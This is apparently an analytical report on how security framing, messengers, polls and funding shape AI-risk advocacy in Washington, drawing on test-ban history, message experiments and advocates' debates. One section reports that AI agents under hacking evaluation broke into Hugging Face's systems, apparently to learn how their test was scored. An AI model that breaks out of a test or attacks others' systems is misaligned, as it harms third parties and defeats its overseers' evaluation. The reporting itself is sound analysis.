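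Scientists entered the debate with unusual credibility. President Eisenhower reportedly said on his deathbed that his science advisers were among the few people in Washington who seemed to be there "to help the country and not help themselves".

Much of the argument was about whether the United States could detect a secret Soviet test. The answer to this seemingly technical question kept changing. Early in 1959, Western negotiators introduced new seismic data that seemed to require many more inspections on Soviet soil, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966). The two governments could not agree that year on how to detect small underground explosions. Barth, a historian of science, gives this as the reason the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground.

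Political views also divided the scientists, and seismic measurements could not resolve those differences. The physicist Hans Bethe supported a ban, while Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, opposed one. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* traces the split to the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. Some government advisers had thought that not building it would show that America sincerely wanted to end the arms race. Teller's camp thought the race would continue until the political conflict behind it was over.

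In about 1962, a writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine called Bethe and Teller the "now-classic example" of honest scientific opinions that rested on political judgement. The writer recalled that Bethe had described the Soviet negotiators as honest a year before Moscow broke the moratorium on testing. The magazine represents the views of Air Force supporters, which may be why the writer chose Bethe's mistake.

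Teller told senators in 1963 that signing the test ban treaty had been a mistake and that ratifying it would be "an enormously greater mistake", Time reported. In a floor debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), one senator said that all the witnesses but one thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks, and he dismissed the exception with "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller". The senator expected Teller to object to any such treaty, so he learned nothing from the objection. He probably undercounted the opposing witnesses, since the September 1963 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists also lists John Foster, who directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Lewis Strauss among the main ones.

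Bethe and Teller argued about a treaty, but suppose that in the model a senator hears two experts disagree about whether a threat exists. Each expert is right 90% of the time and forms his opinion independently. One warns of the threat, which raises her estimate of its probability from 10% to 50%. The other denies it, which brings her estimate back to 10%. If she also notices that each says what his politics would predict, she may pay less attention to both in future.

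The historian Paul Rubinson argues that this was partly the government's doing. His dissertation, *Containing science*, describes how officials answered technical arguments for disarmament by promoting scientists who had equally technical objections. Scientists who gave moral reasons did no better, since officials questioned their loyalty or, as his later book *Redefining Science* describes, dismissed their arguments as "emotional".

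The Senate still approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the Foreign Relations Committee recommended it by 16 to 1. The military chiefs may have helped more than the physicists. Of the four who testified together, only General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force expressed doubts, and Time reported that he too was willing to go along with it. Senators expect generals to want more weapons, so they find a general who accepts a limit more convincing than a scientist who has wanted one for years.

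A Senate subcommittee on military preparedness warned that a nuclear test ban had "serious—perhaps even formidable" disadvantages. The Federation of American Scientists thought the subcommittee's report had less impact because of its clear military emphasis. The federation had wanted a test ban since the 1950s, so it was not a neutral judge. If it was right, a security warning can lose force when it comes only from people whose job is to give such warnings.

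AI scientists who testify are in much the same position as Bethe and Teller. A senator who hears Yoshua Bengio warn about losing control of AI can easily find Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and thinks such fears are exaggerated. The test ban suggests that she won't settle the question by comparing their awards, and she might learn more from a witness whose position she didn't expect.

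### Seven readers of a blunt book

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book does not try to present the danger as an ordinary security problem. Before publication, they sought endorsements from people who had worked in national security. Soares thinks they approached seven. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time.

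The endorsements Soares reproduces in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* vary more than "strong praise" suggests. Jon Wolfsthal, a former national security aide to the president, called the book a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote only that it raised an extremely serious issue. Fiona Hill, who had served on the National Security Council, called it an eloquent plea and serious in every respect. R. P. Eddy, another former council official, called it a warning but said he would "keep betting on humanity". Emma Sky, who had advised the American commander in Iraq, wrote that misaligned AI "could" end civilisation.

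The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre. He doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but conceded that he might be failing to imagine how it could, and he thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Of the six, only Wolfsthal clearly endorsed the book's near-certainty. The others show that people with security backgrounds will take an open discussion of extinction seriously, which is more than many advocates expected.

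The sample can't support much more than that. Even if Soares and Yudkowsky had drawn seven names at random, five favourable answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 96%. But they chose the names themselves and asked for praise to print on a book. People who disliked it could say they were busy. Most of those who replied had left government, so they had less to lose than serving officials and less power to act.

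Soares is open about many of these filters. Most of the famous people he and Yudkowsky emailed without an introduction didn't reply, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. His strongest evidence may be the reaction of the friend who had helped write SB 1047 and favoured a more cautious approach. The endorsements were "slightly breaking" the friend's idea of what Washington would accept. But the friend said the bluntness used in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

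The readers' praise is a little surprising under the model, because Yudkowsky has warned about AI for some two decades and an official could reasonably expect him to do so again, whatever the evidence. But the model treats a warning as a signal that comes without reasons, like a fire alarm, while a book gives reasons. A reader who can follow the argument doesn't have to rely on the author's record. The same would be true of a security briefing that explained how an attack works instead of just announcing one. Yudkowsky and his co-author also had no change of label to explain, because they had been saying much the same thing all along.

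Soares thinks plain speaking works because listeners can tell when someone raises a lesser concern in place of his real one. The lesser concern never quite makes sense, for the same reasons the speaker considers it secondary. At one dinner, he reports, the boldest thing guests would say to an elected official was that AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

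That official was easy to convince because he already believed in the danger. If p is 50% instead of 10%, even the alarmist from the example raises belief to 60%. Someone who finds the idea absurd might react much worse to a blunt warning. Nobody gave the same readers a version of the book that focused on terrorists or China, so their praise can't show that a security framing would have persuaded them less.

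It is also unclear how often officials who privately believe a warning will support it publicly. In mid-2025, Soares wrote that several members of Congress had praised the book to him in private, but none would endorse it publicly. Some may just have been polite, and others may have believed him but worried about what voters or colleagues would say.

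## How the public responds to security messages about AI

Members of Congress who privately accept a warning about AI may keep quiet because they fear their voters. That fear looks exaggerated, at least on policy. In 2026, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted safety rules for advanced AI, whether or not the question mentioned national security. But these polls can't show whether a security message changed anyone's mind. Testing that requires giving similar people different messages and comparing their answers, and few researchers have done this with warnings about AI.

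### Three articles about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an early survey of 2,000 American adults. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the foundation Good Ventures funded the survey, which ran in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release. The results are therefore a poor guide to what Americans think now, but the design is still instructive.

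*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes a survey in which all participants read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then went straight to the questions, while the others first read one of three short news articles. One quoted a senior National Security Council official and said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wanted people to use AI for the good of all humanity.

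Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

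Hawking's article also warned about war but had no clear effect, so advocates can't conclude that warnings about war work and appeals to national strength don't. Because each article had a different speaker and text, the experiment can't separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. People may have listened to Musk because he builds technology himself, or Hawking's talk of humanity may have distracted readers from the warning about war.

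The result could also have been due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

The failure of the official's article is weak evidence too. Even the people who read no article had just heard about an arms race, so the official may have had little to add. An experiment with at most 500 people in each group will also often miss a difference of less than about nine percentage points.

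### Eighteen messages compete

Seven years later, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which warnings would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Both lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

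The researchers used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Suppose a woman sees four messages, which say that AI will take her job, harm her children, help terrorists make a virus, and wipe out humanity. She picks the job message as the most compelling and the extinction message as the least. Her two choices settle five of the six possible pairs. She finds the job message more compelling than the other three, and the messages about children and the virus more compelling than the one about extinction. The researchers still don't know whether she finds the message about children or the one about the virus more compelling.

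Each participant made such a choice 15 times, with four messages picked at random each time, so every message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. If people saw the virus message 100 times and picked it as best 30 times and worst 25 times, it would score 0.05.

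Messages about jobs did best with the public, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons did modestly, and those about existential risk did worst. Campaigners would therefore do better warning about terrorism than about extinction, but they might do better still talking about jobs or children.

Trump voters and the oldest participants liked messages about weapons more than other groups did. This gives only limited support to the common advice to talk to conservatives about security, because it doesn't show that these groups preferred weapons messages to other messages. People aged 65 and over still responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs.

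The method's main weakness is that it measures only relative appeal. A respondent who finds all four messages weak still has to choose one as the most compelling. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, so Trippenbach and colleagues can't say whether any of the 18 messages made people more worried about AI, let alone whether anyone signed a petition. Their focus groups give a reason for doubt, since participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

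The message about losing control of AI came last, but many people still worry about that risk. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% say it concerns them, close to the 57% in their own five-country survey who were concerned about jobs. Someone equally worried about both can still choose the jobs message when asked to pick one.

The ranking also depends on how well the researchers worded individual messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for its theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A single bad message about weapons or extinction could have lowered its theme's average in a similar way. The abstract's claim that existential risk did worst in every demographic group is also overstated, because that theme came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

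### Does "national security" cost 19 points?

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute wrote the questions itself and recruited people from online panels whose members volunteer to take surveys. Support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on the question, and was lowest for testing AI models for national security risks.

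The full questions, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), differ in much more than their framing, so the words "national security" may not account for the whole 19-point drop.

| Policy | Dangers in the question | How people answered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for national security risks | Cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons | For or against, after arguments from both sides | 59% |
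| Formal safety review before release | "Serious risks" | For or against, after arguments from both sides | 65% |
| Safety review instead of a focus on AI opportunity | Cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, threats to infrastructure | Choice between two policies | 69% |
| Compulsory safety tests before release | "Bad actors" turning AI into a weapon | For or against, after arguments from both sides | 71% |
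| Compulsory guardrails instead of no regulation | Biological weapons, AI that evades human control | Choice between two policies | 78% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | Loss of control | Agree or disagree, with no opposing argument | 84% |

The questions behind the 59% and the 78% both mention biological weapons. The larger figure comes from a choice between guardrails and no regulation, which only 8% wanted. Just before answering the national security question, people read that testing could give the government too much influence over companies and slow down American AI. The question about losing control came with no objection, and many people will agree with almost any reasonable statement if nobody argues against it.

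A fairer comparison is between the 59% and the 65%, because both questions were about government checks before release and gave arguments for and against. The question with 59% support justified the checks by national security, and the one with 65% compared AI with "other products that could affect public safety". This is close to comparing a security framing with a product safety framing. Republicans supported the two versions about equally, with 65% for the security version and 66% for the product version. The security version had less support than the product version among Democrats (56% compared with 64%) and independents (56% compared with 65%).

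If the framing caused these differences, security language didn't raise support among Republicans and lowered it among everyone else. That would be awkward for advocates who adopted it to win over Republicans. But the policies also differed. The security question described tests that the government was already arranging with companies, while the other question described a more formal review that White House officials were considering. A researcher could settle this at little expense by describing one policy in both ways and showing each version to a random half of the sample.

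Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support most of the measures that concerned foreign threats. Export controls had the support of 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats, and national security testing had the support of 65% and 56%. The institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample, but the margin for a gap between two parties with about 350 people each is roughly ten points. The nine-point gap on testing could therefore be chance, and the 11-point gap on export controls is only just large enough to take seriously. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports a similar gap, with 72% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats backing one bill on chip exports. The difference between the parties is therefore probably real, but most people in both support these measures.

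The institute's figures put Republican support at 61% for government-led safety standards and 49% for shared standards with other countries. These figures contradict a heading in its charts, which puts Republican support above 65% for every oversight measure tested.

### When the president makes the proposal

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May 2026 for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Of these, 83% were very or somewhat concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could use AI to harm Americans, and 77% supported a plan for the government to test advanced AI for national security risks before release.

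That is 12 points higher than the Republican support for national security testing that the AI Policy Institute found a month later. Any of three differences could explain the gap. ARI told people that President Trump was considering the plan, while the institute's question didn't mention him, and Republicans might well prefer the same policy when it comes from a Republican president (a messenger effect). ARI had also just asked about terrorists and hostile governments, and its question gave no argument against the plan.

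Security institutions might also make persuasive messengers, but the public trusts some more than others. In the 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked people how confident they were in various organisations to develop AI in the public interest. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, about 50% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and 49% in the military, compared with 44% for technology companies, 38% for the National Security Agency and 35% for the CIA. If these figures still held, an advocate would have good reason to choose a messenger from the military over one from an intelligence agency, but little reason to prefer the military to university researchers.

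These figures are old, though, and the question was about who should build AI. People may believe a general's warning that AI is dangerous without wanting him to develop it.

### The executives and the break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it appears, to find out how the test scored them.

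The incident unexpectedly allowed the research firm Engagious to compare two ways of making the same point. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes its focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while listening to a script to show which sentences they like and dislike.

On 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who ran the companies that provided the technology, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Conservatives may have discounted the warnings, as an official might, because they came from people with something to sell. In Seismic's survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests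 and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious dropped the executives and told participants about the Hugging Face attack. Most hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering.

Engagious names no sponsor. It also doesn't report the number of participants or their dial scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. Between rounds, it made other changes to the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had got a poor response, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better, and it added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. The story of the attack was probably the most important change, but the design can't prove it. As in the 2018 experiment, the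 messenger and the message changed together.

Even so, the result is interesting because the story has no foreign enemy. An American company's AI agents attacked another company while trying to understand a test. Advocates often assume they must turn this kind of loss-of-control warning into one about China or terrorists before conservatives will listen. The focus groups suggest that a real event might get conservatives to listen without that change. But advocates can't choose when such events happen, and a story that horrifies people when they first hear it may have less effect once everyone knows it.

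China mattered to the conservatives, who worried more than the liberals about other countries getting chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China. Most of these men wanted a binding international agreement, although opponents of regulation use the same fear to argue for no rules at all.

In the first round, Engagious also found that participants supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing, a way to switch off AI in a crisis and stronger controls on chips. Conservatives liked these better than "more regulation" in general.

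### Rules or a lead over China

Politicians who oppose safety rules often say that Americans want to beat China. Americans do want this when they aren't asked to give anything up for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a RAND-funded survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at 6 or higher, and 37% rated it 10. Answers were almost the same when people were asked how worried they would be if China led.

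RAND concluded that the public shared the administration's view of AI as a race. But the survey asked how important each goal was, so someone could answer 10 for both staying ahead of China and safety rules without indicating which they would choose if they couldn't have both.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. So voters want both safety and the American lead, but most put safety first when the two conflict. The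 article gives no percentages for this choice, so the majority could be narrow or overwhelming.

Another poll is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors and other artists who feel threatened by AI, commissioned the poll and has an obvious interest in the result. Comparing the popularity of two ideas is also different from asking people to trade one for the other.

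Voters seem to want security from AI policy, but they associate it more with control than with speed. When the AI Policy Institute's June survey asked them to choose a goal for AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, and only 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. In another question, 69% preferred safety reviews to a policy of helping American companies develop AI quickly, which 19% chose. These answers are consistent because voters could choose to protect America's advantage in the first question without removing any rules, and the reviews in the second were meant to catch cyberattacks and biological weapons.

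The argument about China may still reduce support for some policies. The institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and told people that opponents feared China would carry on without restrictions. 55% were in favour, the lowest support for any policy in the survey's for-or-against questions. This was also the only question about international agreements, which some Americans dislike for reasons unrelated to China.

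In a larger study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 in the United States. Participants chose between two hypothetical sets of AI rules. Each set was randomly assigned to favour either innovation or safety, to put either the government or companies in charge, and to apply either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could calculate how much each one affected people's choices.

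The preference for safety was the strongest. Averaged over the other features, people chose a set of rules about 56% of the time if it favoured safety and 44% if it favoured innovation. The gap was much the same for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, which suggests that people don't want speed just because a subject sounds military. Americans as a whole had no clear preference between national and international rules, but the preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for the other uses.

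This is encouraging for anyone who fears that security language will make the public demand a race, but the questions were only about how armed forces use AI. No version presented AI itself as a threat to the nation or told respondents that a rival was about to win.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a preregistered survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, asked about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, although the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. This is an association, so it doesn't show that fear caused the support. Perhaps people who think AI is powerful both fear it and want their own army to have it. If so, campaigners who frighten the public about AI may also increase support for the military uses they want governments to limit.

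People who work in national security seem uneasy about the AI race. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing American leadership. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* adds that 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats from AI. The respondents included retired senior officers and former under secretaries. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The finding on catastrophic risk doesn't show that a majority wants to slow down, because "at or above" combines people who think the risk is just acceptable with people who think it is too high.

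### What climate research can add

None of these studies gave people the same warning about AI with and without a security framing. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a method that could be used to do this. In experiments in 2022 and 2023, 7,867 American adults either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or read no message, then answered the same questions. All of the messages were about bias in AI, and none used a security framing.

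A similar experiment could separate the effect of the message from the effect of the messenger. A general and a scientist would each give two warnings, one about national security and one about product safety, so there would be four groups. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two warnings would require about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 1,568 people for each warning, or just over 3,100 in total. That is less than half the number FrameWorks recruited. Testing whether the security warning helped the general five points more than it helped the scientist would require about four times as many people.

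The closest randomised evidence so far comes from climate change. In *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change*, Myers, Nisbet and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read a news article presenting climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to produce hope and other feelings that go with support for action. The security article may have backfired among people who doubted or dismissed climate change, because it tended to make them angry. Advocates usually choose a security framing to reach such people.

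Security messages about AI may not provoke the same anger. Americans had been arguing about climate change along party lines for years by the time of the December 2010 experiment, and a reader who had already taken a side could easily see the security article as a trick. Opinion on AI is much less partisan. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats and Republicans were within six points of each other on most safety measures. If AI becomes as divisive as climate change, the 2010 result will be a better guide to how the public responds.

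The experiment also measured how people felt after reading one article, which is weak evidence of whether they trusted the speaker. Security arguments about climate change are still arguments for cutting emissions, whereas security arguments about AI can lead people to want slower or faster development, depending on whether they fear the technology or a rival who might get it. Two people could be equally alarmed by the same article and want opposite policies, and a test that measured only hope and anger would not detect the difference.

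## How careers and funding affect what people say in public

Researchers choose what speakers say in messaging experiments, but elsewhere speakers choose for themselves, often with an employer, a donor or their next job in mind. People on every side of the AI debate accuse one another of letting money influence what they say. This accusation is hard to check because several processes can lead to the same public statement.

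### Four analysts with the same testimony

Suppose four analysts at one think tank tell a Senate committee that AI could help terrorists make a virus, and none mentions losing control of AI.

Anna privately thinks loss of control is the greater danger, but her director finds the subject embarrassing and she wants to keep her job. If a senator asked about loss of control, she would conceal her view by playing down the danger.

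Ben agrees with Anna and would say so to any senator who asked. He talks about the virus because he expects senators to listen to that. Selective emphasis like this is ordinary in politics, but a senator who later learned what Ben had left out might feel misled.

Carla has worried most about pandemics since graduate school, and the think tank hired her for that reason. It influenced her testimony by choosing someone who already had this concern, without changing what she says.

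Dev arrived worried about loss of control. After three years of grants, invitations and approval from colleagues, he sincerely believes that biology matters more, because he has adapted his beliefs to what he is rewarded for at work.

The table shows which danger each analyst would call the greater one in different situations.

| | In an anonymous survey | If a senator asks | Before taking the job | After leaving for unrelated work |
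|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** (concealment) | Loss of control | Biology | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| **Ben** (selective emphasis) | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| **Carla** (selection) | Biology | Biology | Biology | Biology |
| **Dev** (adaptation) | Biology | Biology | Loss of control | Biology, at least at first |

People who work on AI policy may not trust a survey that claims to be anonymous. Researchers can get round this with a list experiment. Suppose 1,000 of these people take part. Half see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, that losing control of AI worries them more than misuse. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.4, about 50% agree with the fifth statement, though nobody can tell which people they are. If only 20% agree when they have to give their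 names, about 30% are concealing the view. With a typical standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the 50% is about 12 points, so researchers could detect widespread concealment but not a few cases. Nobody seems to have tried this method on people who work on AI policy.

To tell Carla's case from Dev's, a researcher needs to know what they thought before anyone hired them. A fellowship programme could compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should start with similar views, so if only the winners later moved towards their funder's opinions, the fellowship probably caused the change.

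### Soares on talking about biology instead

Nate Soares claims in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people whose real fear is superintelligence often talk to politicians about AI and biological weapons instead, because they expect that to be better received. He thinks too many people in Washington do this.

He gives several reasons why this backfires, besides his view that listeners notice when a stated concern isn't the real one. An advocate gets little time with a member of Congress, and discussing biology leaves less of it for superintelligence. A legislator who has just begun to worry about losing control of AI may drop the thought when the expert in the room doesn't mention it. Someone who shares the larger fear may dislike the smaller measure and become an opponent. And an advocate who comes back a year later to say that everyone is going to die will have less credibility.

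Soares suspects that people feel uncomfortable saying something far from the consensus and mistake that discomfort for evidence that the audience would react badly. He doesn't blame money. If he is right, many of these people are emphasising the wrong thing because they misjudge their listeners, and better information could change their minds even if they kept the same jobs.

Soares also anticipates the objection that many people in Washington really care about AI and biology. He bets that these people would no longer want to deal with biology first if the whole world already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. Carla still would, though, and Soares doesn't know how many people are like her. The government has long employed people to worry about biological weapons, and at least some of them are probably sincere.

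Soares has interests of his own. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to Persuasion, and he ended the post by asking readers to pre-order the blunt book he had co-written. His institute is known for blunt warnings, so he risks less by giving them than a Senate aide would. The four explanations apply to him as well, though this doesn't make him insincere.

Two comments on his post support him from experience. A former organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, had expected people to join for other reasons and start worrying about extinction later. The group got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 people called "Artists Against Generative AI", and nobody responded. Its media campaigns about copyright did little better. The organiser now thinks the group should lead with extinction in everything it does. This is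 one group's failure, and perhaps the material was poor. But it usefully complements surveys in which people rate messages about jobs as the most compelling, because PauseAI was asking people to act.

Another commenter, who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023, recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI". The description fits Gladstone's plan for the State Department, which did include the word "extinction". The commenter thought the caution made sense in 2023 but not in 2025, and credited the change mostly to Aschenbrenner's essay.

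### The replies to Soares

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, disagreed with much of the post. Soares had suggested that people sound hesitant in front of politicians because they are unsure whether the risk is 25% or 90%, and forget that either figure is outrageous. Shlegeris said he didn't know anyone who had lost the courage to state their views for that reason. The people he knew who had worked on SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, were happy to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced so few constraints.

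Soares replied that even this was too timid. He argued that someone who sees a car heading for a cliff shouts "stop" rather than proposing a discussion of "gravity risks". He also distinguished between saying such things in private and writing them into a bill, and SB 1047 alluded to extinction only faintly, if at all.

They also argued about the bill's chances. Shlegeris thought a stricter version would have been easier to attack. He couldn't see who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, and thought the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, openly aimed at the risk of extinction, not the same one with more restrictions. He remembered telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he admitted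 that hindsight might have affected his memory. If he remembered correctly, the two men largely agree about the odds but disagree about whether a bill that fails can still be worth proposing.

Shlegeris attributed the change of mood in Washington almost entirely to better AI. Soares gave more credit to people who had spent two years explaining the danger bluntly to members of Congress. Nobody can tell from the timing which explanation is right, because the models improved during the same years that the advocates were talking to Congress.

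Other commenters pointed out that people who sound more moderate than Soares may actually hold more moderate views. One agreed that people should stop sounding ashamed of their concerns but did not believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Another said that for someone who puts the risk at 25%, a badly designed halt could leave the world worse off. This commenter compared confident calls for a halt with those of Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah gone but disliked what followed.

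Soft language is also weak evidence that people are hiding their views. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that includes AI killing almost everyone. A commenter complained that its forecasters often use softer phrases in interviews, such as AI "taking over". They can hardly be hiding a view they have published, and may have chosen the softer words out of politeness.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller accused AI companies of paying so much, sometimes millions of dollars a year, that employees ignore their own ethical doubts. He also thought many safety advocates go easy on these employees because they are friends, housemates or old classmates. If so, advocates may hold back to protect a friendship even when no job is at stake, and cutting their financial ties to the companies wouldn't change that.

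Boaz Barak said he works on alignment at OpenAI because he takes the risk seriously. A commenter called Drake, who helps make models more capable at Anthropic, thinks his work reduces the risk of extinction on balance, but he put the chance that it is "a horrible mistake" at around 25%. Drake clearly isn't hiding his doubts, since he volunteered an embarrassing number in public. Miller dismissed his comment as special pleading, but we can't tell from Drake's salary whether he chose a job that suited his beliefs or came to hold beliefs that suited his job.

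### Foundations and fellowships

Much of the money for work on AI risk comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its funds come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported CSET, RAND and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government.

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He thought the network might crowd out other worries about AI and benefit large AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. The fellows' employers included Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet that drew on Bordelon's article.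 The three senators were working with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation at the time.

A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such placements. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, let alone draft legislation that its associates might profit from. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme doesn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that the fellows disagree about AI's existential dangers, according to TYT (2023).

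Even if Zwetsloot is right that Horizon doesn't select for opinions, applicants may select themselves. A graduate who is worried about AI is more likely to apply for a fellowship on AI policy than one who thinks the subject is overblown. Fellows' views could also become more alike as they learn which ones lead to the next job. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity adviser's favourable account written for donors, reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. That is a sign of success for a donor, but it also means that none of them left for unrelated work, where they might have talked more freely.

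Open Philanthropy openly advertised for fellows to start work in 2022, particularly on AI and biotechnology, and promised them full funding, so *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) is only partly fair in describing the influence as covert. But a lobbyist who met one of these fellows in a senator's office might not have known who paid the salary, and most voters certainly wouldn't have.

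RAND, too, had access to officials. Its president, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny had also sat on Horizon's advisory board. Heads of organisations often tell staff that their work matters, but his remark is still decent evidence that RAND had influence. It isn't evidence that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to conclude.

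Many safety advocates supported SB 1047 and the largest AI companies opposed it, which counts against the suspicion that the network serves AI companies.

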